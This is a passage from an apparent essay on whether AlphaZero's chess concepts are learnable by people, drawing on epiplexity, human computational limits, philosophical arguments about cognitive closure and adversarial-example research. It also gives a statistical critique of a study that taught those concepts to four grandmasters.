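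A pseudorandom string looks like the coin tosses, but a program has produced it from a short secret key. Suppose the key has 256 bits. The string's Shannon entropy is then at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a little more than that. Yet Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer without the key, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to that of true coin tosses. An observer could write one particular key into a program, but the program would then work for only one of 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. With the key, the same observer could predict every bit. (The proof concerns what happens as strings grow longer, so the figures here are only an illustration.)

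### What computation can add

Finzi and colleagues also tested whether simple rules can produce structure that a limited observer has to learn. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from the old values of that cell and its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

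With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row, and there was little structure or randomness to measure. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the rows were almost purely random to them. With rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so more computation doesn't always mean there is more to learn.

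Another experiment with rule 54 is closer to chess. Some models had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others could write out the rows in between. With little compute, the direct models did better. Their epiplexity grew with more compute, probably because they were learning about patterns that travel along the row and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned just to apply the rule over and over. Knowing about the traveling patterns was useful only when there was too little compute to do this.

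Finzi and colleagues interpret AlphaZero in a similar way. With unlimited computing power, the best strategy is minimax, which contains little information. AlphaZero can't search to the end of the game, so it relies on regularities that were produced by computation during training and stored in a large network.

This is an interpretation, because the researchers did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The number of parameters can't replace that measurement, since it can greatly overstate how much a network has learned. Their theory also guarantees much less structure than the interpretation requires. They prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that logarithm is only about 20. The case for large amounts of structure therefore depends on experiments like the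 one with rule 54.

If the interpretation is right, AlphaZero's concepts are shortcuts suited to the amount of computation it can do. A program that examines tens of thousands of positions per move can leave short tactics to the search and use its network for slow plans. A person who examines a few hundred may need different shortcuts, even if both are working on the same problem. We should expect some of AlphaZero's concepts to be of little use to people, and some good human advice to be useless to AlphaZero.

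### People as observers with a budget

Finzi and colleagues note that one could restrict the programs by memory or in other ways instead of by time. They don't apply the definition to people, so the extension that follows is my own.

The definition can be adapted to a particular person by replacing the programs that run within time *T* with those the person can learn and carry out, given a stated amount of time and stated aids. The best of these programs measures the structure that the data have for that person, and whatever it fails to predict is random to them. If a player can use the short rule in the table above but not the longer one, positions that only the longer rule gets right will look like arbitrary exceptions. A move is inscrutable to this player if a program within the machine's budget can predict it but no program within the player's budget can.

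Nobody can calculate this number for a real person. Estimating it is difficult even for networks, since *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that the two standard ways to estimate epiplexity don't give the continuous, easily computed signal that training requires. People also don't automatically find the best program they could run. The extension is helpful mainly because anyone who says a concept takes too much computation has to state the computational budget.

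Blum and Vempala (2017), in *The Complexity of Human Computation*, sketch such a budget for one small task, making up passwords in one's head. They model a person as a computer with two memories. Long-term memory has almost unlimited room but is slow to write to, and people read from it without writing to it while they work on a problem. Short-term memory is fast but holds only two or three items. Once someone has memorized a string, the whole string counts as one item.

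In one of their methods, the user memorizes a digit for each letter of the alphabet. The digits should be random, but this example uses 1 for A, 2 for B and so on, keeping only the last digit of each number. The letters of GMAIL then become 7, 3, 1, 9 and 2. The user starts with the last of these, 2, and adds the five digits to it one at a time, keeping only the last digit of each total. The totals are 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4. The totals below 5 form the password, 2324.

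Blum and Vempala count the effort of preparing separately from the effort of each use. Memorizing the digits takes about an hour, including rehearsals over the following years. A name with *n* letters then takes 5*n* − 2 mental steps, or 23 for GMAIL. At half a second to a second per step, the user has the password in less than 25 seconds.

They insist on exact counts because the usual distinctions in computer science don't work at this scale. Computer scientists regard a method that takes 10^(*x*/10) steps on an input of *x* characters as much worse than one that takes 10(*x* + 10), because the number of steps grows exponentially. But the exponential method takes fewer steps for inputs of up to 25 characters, which is about the most a person can handle. The best method for a machine may therefore be a poor one for a person. For example, a person who wants to know whether 91 is prime should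 just try dividing it by small numbers, although this method is hopeless for very large ones.

Combining methods is also harder for people than for computers. In standard theory, if a computer can carry out two procedures efficiently, it can also efficiently feed the result of one into the other. Blum and Vempala point out that this fails for people, who may have no room in short-term memory for the intermediate result. If AlphaZero's concepts are mostly combinations of familiar ideas, a grandmaster might know all the parts and still be unable to use the combination. Practice could help by turning a combination into a single memorized item.

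Blum and Vempala mention speed chess as an example of the kind of task they have in mind, but they analyze only simple operations on letters and digits. A grandmaster recognizes many patterns at a glance, and their model doesn't specify how much effort that takes. Counting steps will therefore tend to underestimate what strong players can do.

This view holds for explicit calculation, such as the invented 200-term formula for judging pawn structures. Suppose each term takes four steps: find the feature on the board, recall its weight, add the weight to the total and move on. One position then takes 800 steps, or roughly 7 to 13 minutes, and comparing ten positions before a move takes more than an hour. Memorizing the formula is much more realistic. A player would have to store 200 features and their weights, or 400 items, and Blum and Vempala note that schoolchildren regularly memorize the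 272 words of the Gettysburg Address (although meaningful text is easier to remember than numbers).

### Finding, learning and applying

People can learn the pawn formula with reasonable effort, but using it during a game takes too much computation. Calling a concept "too expensive" hides the difference between learning it and using it. It also hides the effort of finding the concept, which the cognitive window leaves out.

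| | Finding it | Learning it from someone who has it | Applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is | Takes some insight | Minutes | Seconds |
| The two prime factors of a very large number | May be infeasible | As long as it takes to read them | One multiplication to check them |
| The first 100,000 digits of π | Easy for a computer | 10–15 years, for a champion memorizer | Many hours to recite them all |
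| The 200-term pawn formula | A long training run | Perhaps days | More than an hour per move |

Only the work of finding a concept can be done once for everybody. A grandmaster doesn't have to play 44 million games to benefit from what AlphaZero found in them. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's computing capacity cannot be transferred to people, but that it may lead to new ideas that people can be taught.

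Epiplexity largely ignores how hard it is to find a program. As *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) observes, it measures how much structure is available in principle, regardless of how learning happens. Practical estimates include the computation needed to train a network, but the definition is based on the best program, as if someone had already found it. So even if a person could run a program that predicts AlphaZero's moves well, they might never find it.

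How hard a rule is to learn depends heavily on what the teacher provides. Suppose a position has 30 yes-or-no features, and the answer is "win" if an odd number of the features in a secret subset are present. Anyone who knows the subset can apply this rule by counting. But Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that, for rules of this type, a learner who sees random examples and has too little memory needs exponentially more examples as the number of features grows. A teacher who can choose the examples needs only 30, each with a single feature present, and one who can name the subset can teach the rule in a sentence.

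Grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study got well-chosen examples and lines of play, but no description in words of the concept they were meant to learn. AlphaZero can't supply one, and the researchers had no reliable way to write one. If AlphaZero's concept has a short description, the study's results could make it look harder to learn than it is.

The effort of applying a concept is the hardest to avoid, because a player has to make it in every game. It can even change which move is best. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions, whereas people often choose a safer move that gives them fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose a sharp plan scores 0.8 points on average if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, and nothing otherwise. A player who finds each move 90% of the time finds all five 59% of the time, so the plan is worth about 0.47 points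 to them. They should prefer a quiet move worth 0.6, even if they have learned the concept behind the sharp plan perfectly. AlphaZero would almost always find the five moves, so it should choose the sharp plan.

### When a cost is as final as a difference in kind

A concept can stay out of people's reach even when the only obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find it. For example, a short, fast program can generate a pseudorandom string from a short key, but an observer without the key can't find the pattern in any realistic amount of time.

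*The program is still there* (2026) proves a sharper version, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. The paper shows that some strings of *N* bits can be generated by fast programs of only about √*N* bits, yet no efficient method has a realistic chance of finding even a fast program of *N*/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, a fast program of about 1,000 bits would exist, but an efficient search would have no realistic chance of finding even one of 500,000 bits. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), an efficient search would succeed.

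A computation can also be practically impossible for one observer but easy for another. Blum and Vempala describe a method for generating random-looking digits in one's head, and show that a computer can break it for ten-digit inputs in at most 10¹⁵ operations, which they estimate would take a laptop under three hours. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years.

The same is true of AlphaZero's network. In principle, someone could evaluate a chess position by working through the network with pencil and paper. If the network has 20 million parameters and uses most of them once for each of the 64 squares, one evaluation requires more than a billion multiplications. At ten seconds each, these would take about 400 years. The only obstacle is the amount of arithmetic, but it is enough to prevent a chess player from using the network this way.

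This objection is strong against the claim that concepts are within reach if they merely take a lot of computation. It is weaker against the view that the amount of computation is what makes concepts inscrutable, because it matters whether the computation is needed to find a concept or to learn and apply it. In the case of the pseudorandom string, the obstacle is finding the key, and anyone who has the key can remove that obstacle by sharing it. AlphaZero has already done the computation needed to find its concepts, as computers have for endgame tablebases and AI proofs. People would still have to learn and apply them, and the results from cryptography don't show how hard that is for chess. A plan that takes AlphaZero thousands of simulations to justify might have a short rule that works nine times out of ten, or it might have none.

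This view predicts that people will do better on AlphaZero's concepts when they have more resources. Researchers could test this by teaching a concept and then giving similar puzzles under three conditions: one minute per puzzle, one hour, and one hour with permission to take notes and move the pieces. They could do the same with a familiar concept that requires about as much calculation. If extra time and aids help equally with both, there is little reason to think AlphaZero's concept is special. If they help only with the familiar one, the amount of computation needed to apply AlphaZero's concept is probably not the main problem. The lesson may have failed, or the result could be early evidence for cognitive closure, the idea that human minds cannot grasp some concepts whatever resources they have.

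## The view that some machine concepts are alien in kind

A concept is alien in kind if no combination of time, memory, notation, tools and teaching would let a person grasp it, so calling a concept alien is a claim about every possible lesson. If some combination would be enough, the concept is only hard to learn, even if nobody could ever have those resources in practice.

The tools in the budget can't replace the person's brain, because a different kind of mind might grasp anything, and they can't do the thinking for the person. Researchers often use the word "alien" more loosely. For instance, Hewitt and colleagues describe the AlphaZero concepts that Schut and colleagues taught as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction under this definition.

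### Minds that cannot form a concept

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys couldn't even with more time, such as what an electron is. Human minds also work according to some set of principles, and McGinn sees no guarantee that these principles allow us to solve every problem we can notice.

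He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could never think of an atom, so it could not understand our physics. It could still notice the events that atoms explain, but they would always puzzle it. The puzzle would come from the mind's own limits, since atoms themselves are not mysterious. A grandmaster who sees that Qc1 works but can't form the idea that explains why might be in the same position.

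This makes closure a coherent possibility, but it doesn't show that people are closed to any particular concept. McGinn's candidate for such a concept is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. He calls the long failure to find it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". One reason for caution is his own example of John Locke, who thought in the 17th century that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the closure thesis is an intuition rather than an argument and that it fits poorly with intellectual history.

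### Features that predict well and look like noise

Image classifiers, networks that label pictures, provide more concrete evidence. In a well-known case, researchers added a faint, calculated pattern to a picture of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many at first thought the errors were bugs.

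Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the classifiers were responding to something real. Suppose *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and *f*(*x*) is the strength of some feature in picture *x*. The feature is useful if it goes with the right label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst small change δ:

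useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

robust: E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

Here E is the average over pictures, and ρ and γ are positive numbers. For example, suppose certain pixels are one shade lighter than average in cat pictures and one shade darker in dog pictures. This pattern identifies every picture, so it is useful. But an attacker who can change each pixel by two shades can turn +1 into −1, so the pattern isn't robust. If the ears differ from the average by 50 shades, the same attack only reduces the difference to 48, so the ears are still a reliable clue.

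To test whether the fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each picture in a training set until a classifier put it in a chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

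| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer, because every dog has the same wrong label. A network that learned only what people see would do worse than guessing. So the faint patterns do contain information about real dogs and cats. (In the random version, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features that leaked through.)

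These features may still be within the reach of human thought. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that a predictive feature may be an artifact, a by-product of the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but it isn't part of the scene. Other features may be real even though people can't perceive them. Some animals have an extra type of color receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us.

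Buckner thinks researchers can't yet tell which of the classifiers' features are artifacts. One of his suggestions is to check whether different machine learning methods find the same feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes such a comparison and finds that the fragile features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. This suggests many of them are shortcuts peculiar to one style of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial pictures don't use such features and only exploit the blind spots of one network.

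People may also be less blind to these features than the panda example suggests. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which small changes to pictures misled people who had little time to look. In a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, people who guessed which labels a computer had given to nonsense images did better than chance on most of them. But those images were plainly visible, so the study shows that people can anticipate a classifier's judgments and doesn't test whether they can sense faint patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some faint patterns are entangled with visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they look.

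In these cases people mainly lack the eyesight, and instruments can make up for that. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but physicists understand it well. To show that a classifier's feature is alien, researchers would have to amplify it until people could see it, give them long training with it, and find that they still couldn't use it.

A chess player can see or look up everything in AlphaZero's input, such as where the pieces stand and how close the game is to the fifty-move limit. An alien chess concept would therefore have to be alien because of how it combines information that is already available to people.

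Nobody has confirmed that any machine concept is alien in kind, but few people have looked for one that is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines concepts in a way that allows for some that people can't describe. It also notes that most of this research focuses on concepts that people readily understand.

### Fodor's argument that learning adds nothing

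Jerry Fodor's doubts about learning new concepts suggest why some combinations might stay out of reach. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) reviews three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. Suppose an experimenter uses the word "dax" for anything small or red. The learner thinks of possible rules, compares them with examples and keeps the one that fits best. But to think of the rule "small or red", the learner must already be able to combine those ideas. The examples change what the learner believes about the word "dax" without supplying a new concept.

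In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) uses the name Fodor's Circle for a problem with learning concepts by testing hypotheses. The learner must already have a concept to test hypotheses about it, but nobody can learn a concept they already have. If Fodor is right, learning can't expand the range of things a mind can represent (its expressive power). A person whose basic concepts can't express AlphaZero's idea would then never think of the right hypothesis, however many prototypes they saw.

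Fodor's argument applies to AlphaZero too. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a network's design determines in advance every setting of its weights that training could reach, and that training only selects among them. So Fodor's argument doesn't show that networks can represent more than people can. Anyone who thinks they can needs a separate reason to believe that people start with a narrower range.

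Fodor also allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them. In the 2008 version of his view, people learn a stereotype from examples, and the brain then turns it into a concept by a process that involves no reasoning. If that is possible, a grandmaster who studies prototypes could acquire AlphaZero's concept, though Fodor wouldn't call this learning.

Susan Carey counts a concept as new only if the learner's old concepts can't express it, and she argues that children learn such concepts. Her main example is number. A child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a list of words without meaning, then connects the first few words with small sets of objects and notices that each next word goes with one more object. By extending this pattern, the child becomes able to represent numbers it couldn't represent before.

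The philosopher Georges Rey replied that the child must have had the raw ability to express these numbers all along. He accepts that Carey's account describes growth in what a mind can express in practice, but denies that it describes growth in what the mind could express in principle. Growth in practice is what matters to someone trying to learn from AlphaZero. Carey's account also suggests teaching a concept by giving it an empty name, attaching the name to a few clear cases, and letting players work out the rest.

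Rule and Piantadosi question whether people have any expressive power left to gain. A system is Turing-universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. People master Turing-universal programming languages and reason about what programs will do, so Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds are Turing-universal too. If concepts are computations, such a mind can in principle express every concept a machine can have.

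People have limited memory, and Rule and Piantadosi think that this makes true concept learning possible. Suppose a person can combine at most five basic ideas at once. They can't express a concept that needs six. But if they first learn two groups of three ideas and name each group, they can express the concept by combining the two names, which takes less memory.

### What pencil and paper can settle

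The physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch rejects the suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks that claiming we lack something no machine could supply amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

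McGinn has already answered the second half of this argument. An explanation can exist and be entirely natural even if one type of mind can't grasp it, just as electrons are natural even though monkeys can't understand them.

The first half relies on a person being able to carry out any program, given enough time, pencils and paper. Someone who did the centuries of arithmetic that AlphaZero's network needs to evaluate one position could work out how strongly the concept vector is present. But they might not know which pieces are responsible, and they might have to redo the arithmetic to find out how the score would change if a pawn moved.

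A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* similarly objects that understanding a result includes fitting it into a picture of the world, and that people can understand some things without computing them. The ability to follow the steps therefore shows that people can execute any program, but not that they can understand every one.

Rule and Piantadosi claim that people can construct and analyze virtually any computation, as well as execute it. As evidence, they mention universal systems that people have mastered, some with fewer than two dozen rules. But someone can understand a simple system without understanding everything it produces. The rules of chess are also simple, and people who know them perfectly still find the move Qc1 puzzling.

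The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys makes this more precise in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know, at that time, all the parts of the process that are relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all these parts. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees.

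The person doing the arithmetic knows every multiplication, so the network is no longer opaque to that person if the multiplications are the relevant parts. If the relevant parts include the reason these multiplications favor good moves, the network may be as opaque as before. A concept would be alien if people could not understand such a reason because of the kind of mind they have.

We also have to decide what belongs to a person's nature. If it includes a normal lifespan, any calculation that takes centuries is essentially opaque, and we can no longer distinguish alien concepts from those that only take too much time or paper to work through. To preserve this distinction, we have to hold the kind of mind fixed while allowing a longer life and more paper.

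Claims about opacity often leave unclear whether a model's concepts are alien in kind. The Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. That is a limit on speed, and the model's concepts could still be hard to learn, alien or ordinary.

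### Concepts that only lack a word

A concept that is neither alien nor difficult to learn might still be hard to discuss because it has no name. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but the description could be long and clumsy. They ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they mention one. A short word lets people refer to a concept easily and combine it with others, as in "houseboat".

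Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught invented words to a small language model. They adjusted only the numbers that represent each new word until the word produced a certain kind of answer, such as flattery or a single sentence. They then questioned the model about the word, had another model turn its answers into a description, and used that description in place of the word. Over seven concepts, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the target, and the descriptions closed 83%. When they asked the model for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Requests for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of the model's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened a second model's answers, though few people would expect the word to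 have this effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a related method and finds that models sometimes give only a generic description. The seven concepts were all familiar to people, and the researchers tested the descriptions only on models, so it remains unknown whether an invented word would help a person learn an idea that began in a machine.

### Teaching one concept on a rising budget

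Researchers could compare these views by teaching the machine's concept with increasing levels of resources. As a control, they would teach a concept that other people have learned but that is equally new to the participants, combines about as many familiar features and requires about as much calculation. They would randomly assign each strong player to one concept and one level of resources, then test the players on positions they hadn't seen.

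Larger budgets would include more hours, more examples and better aids. The largest might include a program that shows the concept's score for any position during lessons, but not during the test. At each budget, half the players could also get a name for the concept, which would show whether lacking a word for it was part of the problem.

The scores below are invented. They show two ways the experiment might turn out.

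| Budget | Control concept | Machine concept, steady improvement | Machine concept, flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 hours, 4 examples | 38% | 28% | 25% |
| 10 hours, 20 examples, written notes | 52% | 36% | 26% |
| 50 hours, 100 examples, a board for moving pieces | 67% | 47% | 24% |
| 250 hours, 500 examples, the scoring program | 78% | 59% | 25% |

Steady improvement would support the view that the concept takes people a lot of effort to learn. It would also refute the claim that the concept is alien, provided that the players learned the concept itself and not a rough substitute made of familiar ideas. To check this, the researchers could include positions where the machine concept leads to a different move than the best familiar rule of thumb.

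A flat line would count toward a difference in kind, because the same sort of lessons worked for the control concept.

Failure at every budget tried still wouldn't prove that people can't learn the concept, because the next budget might succeed. Learning can also be sudden, as it was for some of the models that Finzi and colleagues trained. People may likewise make no progress until they have learned some missing part. A student who doesn't know fractions could study examples of calculus for a year and learn very little.

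The control might also be a poor match, because the researchers can count features and moves but can't measure how hard a concept is to learn if nobody has ever learned it. Or the concept vector might be an accident or a blend of several ideas, with nothing coherent to learn. That would be less likely if a student network of a different origin learned the concept.

A small gain could also go unnoticed. If 20 players answer 20 puzzles each and get 25% right, the standard error of the group's score is about two percentage points, or more if the players differ in strength. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of five points.

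We say that monkeys can't understand electrons based on more than a flat learning curve. We also know some of what understanding electrons requires, including mathematical language, which monkeys don't have. A convincing case that a chess concept is alien would need a similar account of which ability people lack.

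## What people learned when machines taught them

A person who scores better after a machine's lesson may have learned the machine's concept, or may only have become better at the exercise. For example, a chess player might read a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero plays a quiet move instead of attacking. The player then has a good reason to try quiet moves in the next dozen positions, even without knowing why they work.

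### Lessons for four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom they thank by name in the 2023 preprint. One had an Elo rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each player worked on three or four concepts that had passed the student-network and novelty filters. The players got different concepts so that the researchers could try as many as possible.

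In the first phase, a player solved four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. In the third, the player solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move.

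| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives only percentages, and the counts come from the 2025 journal version. The fourth player's final score is 44% in the preprint, which is 7 of 16, but 7 of 15 in the journal version. The journal version also reports a gain of 6 percentage points for this player, which fits 7 of 16, so one of its two figures is probably wrong.

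### How strong the numbers are

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. A standard way to compare two proportions is to divide their difference by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ is 0.25, *p*₂ is 0.47, and *p*, the proportion for both phases combined, is 0.36. The result is about 2.33, or 2.25 if the fourth player's last score was 7 of 16. If the lesson had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

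That calculation treats the 103 answers as independent and the puzzles as equally hard, but each player supplied at least 24 answers, and puzzles on the same concept resemble one another. The result also depends heavily on the first player. Without that player, *z* falls to about 1.5, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

Schut and colleagues also report the scores by concept. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is in line with the pooled test.

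The first player's jump from 0 to 5 also calls for caution, because someone who happens to get every puzzle wrong the first time will usually do better the second time, whatever happens in between. This tendency, called regression to the mean, may help explain why the lowest scorer gained the most and the highest scorer the least. It doesn't explain why the whole group improved, since the researchers didn't choose the players for their low scores.

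The players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but four people and about a hundred answers are too few to measure by how much. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and want a larger study.

### A bishop move that costs no time

Schut and colleagues give the most detail on a concept where the player went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one of the first-phase puzzles, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster played 9.Be3, a natural move toward the center. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop further along the same diagonal, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then drops back to e3. This gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. It is Black's turn in both cases, so White has lost no time.

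The position of this pawn decides one of the lines that AlphaZero calculated:

1. Black castles. White's knight captures a knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
2. Black's other knight jumps to g4. This opens the diagonal behind it, so that a black bishop now attacks the queen.
3. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight with a pawn.
4. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

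By the usual count, White has given up nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six. White has no quick checkmate to justify this and simply goes on developing pieces. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves the black king vulnerable, but has a lost position if the pawn is on h7.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and explained why. Once the pawn is on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 no longer works well, and White can target the h6 pawn with an advance of its own. These reasons are sound, but any grandmaster would have understood them before the study. The researchers think the new element is the queen sacrifice, which the published comment doesn't mention. The sacrifice is also missing from the line AlphaZero rated most likely, where Black exchanges knights first. This puzzle could therefore remind a player to provoke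 a weakness before retreating, yet fail to teach the part that may be new.

In the third phase, the same grandmaster found two of AlphaZero's moves for this concept. One was 24.Bb3, which forces a black rook to defend a pawn passively before White starts to play on the other side of the board. The other was 22...Bc6, which stops White from advancing a pawn and brings Black's bishop and rook into the game. The first resembles 9.Bg5 because both bishop moves make the opponent concede something small before the main plan begins. The second resembles it less closely. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what their examples of the concept have in common.

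A player can also easily gain two puzzles out of four by luck. Suppose a player has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, both before and after the lesson. The chance of solving none of the first four is 32%, and the chance of solving at least two of the next four is 26%, so both happen about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, we should expect roughly one such jump even if nobody learned anything.

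The preprint describes another concept with a gain of two puzzles, which involves controlling the center in unorthodox ways. In the third phase, the player found AlphaZero's first move, 10.Ndf4, but missed the later retreat of White's other knight to g1, where a knight starts the game. This retreat is arguably the most distinctive part of the plan, because it breaks the rule that players should finish developing their pieces before moving one again. The player still got full credit because the score depends only on the first move.

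### A pawn move that the player saw and rejected

The lesson didn't work for a concept that involves playing for space and active pieces when behind in material. In one position from the first phase, White was a pawn down, and the grandmaster correctly chose g4, a pawn advance on the same side as White's king. AlphaZero's lines also included a quiet queen move to g2, followed by a slow advance of the pawns. The grandmaster said the queen move was nice but "didn't occur to me."

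In the third phase, White could again try to win back material or play for space. AlphaZero plays 18.a4 and keeps pushing this pawn to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered 18.a4 but rejected it because Black can answer by moving a rook to c5, which keeps the extra material. AlphaZero allows this move because it rates the rook as badly placed on c5. By the study's scoring, the player went from a right answer to a wrong one. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player didn't learn the concept and may have needed more examples.

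Here the player found the right move and misjudged a position one move later. If the concept is that activity can be worth more than material, the player failed to apply it. But perhaps the player knew this and couldn't calculate far enough to see that it held in this position. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* favors this kind of explanation, and adds that weighing ideas is often harder than finding them.

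In their third-phase comments, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, but suggest that the players had learned the concept and trusted strategies they knew better. If so, the scores understate the learning. However, strong players consider several moves in any position, so they may have mentioned AlphaZero's move just as often before the lesson. The researchers collected comments in every phase, so they could count how often the move came up in the first and third phases. A clear rise would be good evidence that the lesson changed what the players notice. The researchers can't release individual answers for privacy reasons, but they could publish these two totals without identifying anyone.

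Some wrong answers contain no information about learning. In one endgame, AlphaZero moves a rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred moving it to e1 or moving the king. The position is a draw, and many other moves are just as good. The researchers give this puzzle as an example of how their method for choosing prototypes can fail.

### The missing comparison group

Every player in the study saw AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved without the solutions. They might have improved just from spending hours on a dozen difficult puzzles of the same kind. Michie's standard for machine teaching requires a comparison with people who study alone, partly for this reason.

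Schut and colleagues also suggest that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves every day. That is fair, but even a top player has to decide how long to spend on an odd-looking move, and seeing a dozen examples in which such a move was right would change that decision.

One grandmaster's comments show what such a general lesson might look like. In a first-phase puzzle, this player sacrificed a bishop to attack the king, which leads only to a draw. AlphaZero keeps its advantage by protecting a pawn with the modest move f3. After reading the analysis, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and considered AlphaZero's move strong but still within the human perspective. A player who learned from this to be more patient would choose quieter moves in the third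 phase, and some of them would match AlphaZero's regardless of the concept being taught.

A second comparison would separate this general lesson from the particular concepts without requiring more grandmasters. Each player could take the first-phase puzzles for four concepts, see AlphaZero's solutions for only two of them, and then solve new puzzles for all four. If scores rose more on the taught concepts than on the untaught ones, the players had learned something specific to those concepts, and not just something about AlphaZero's style or the exercise. The researchers ran a similar check on their student networks, but not on people.

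### Passing a strategy down five generations

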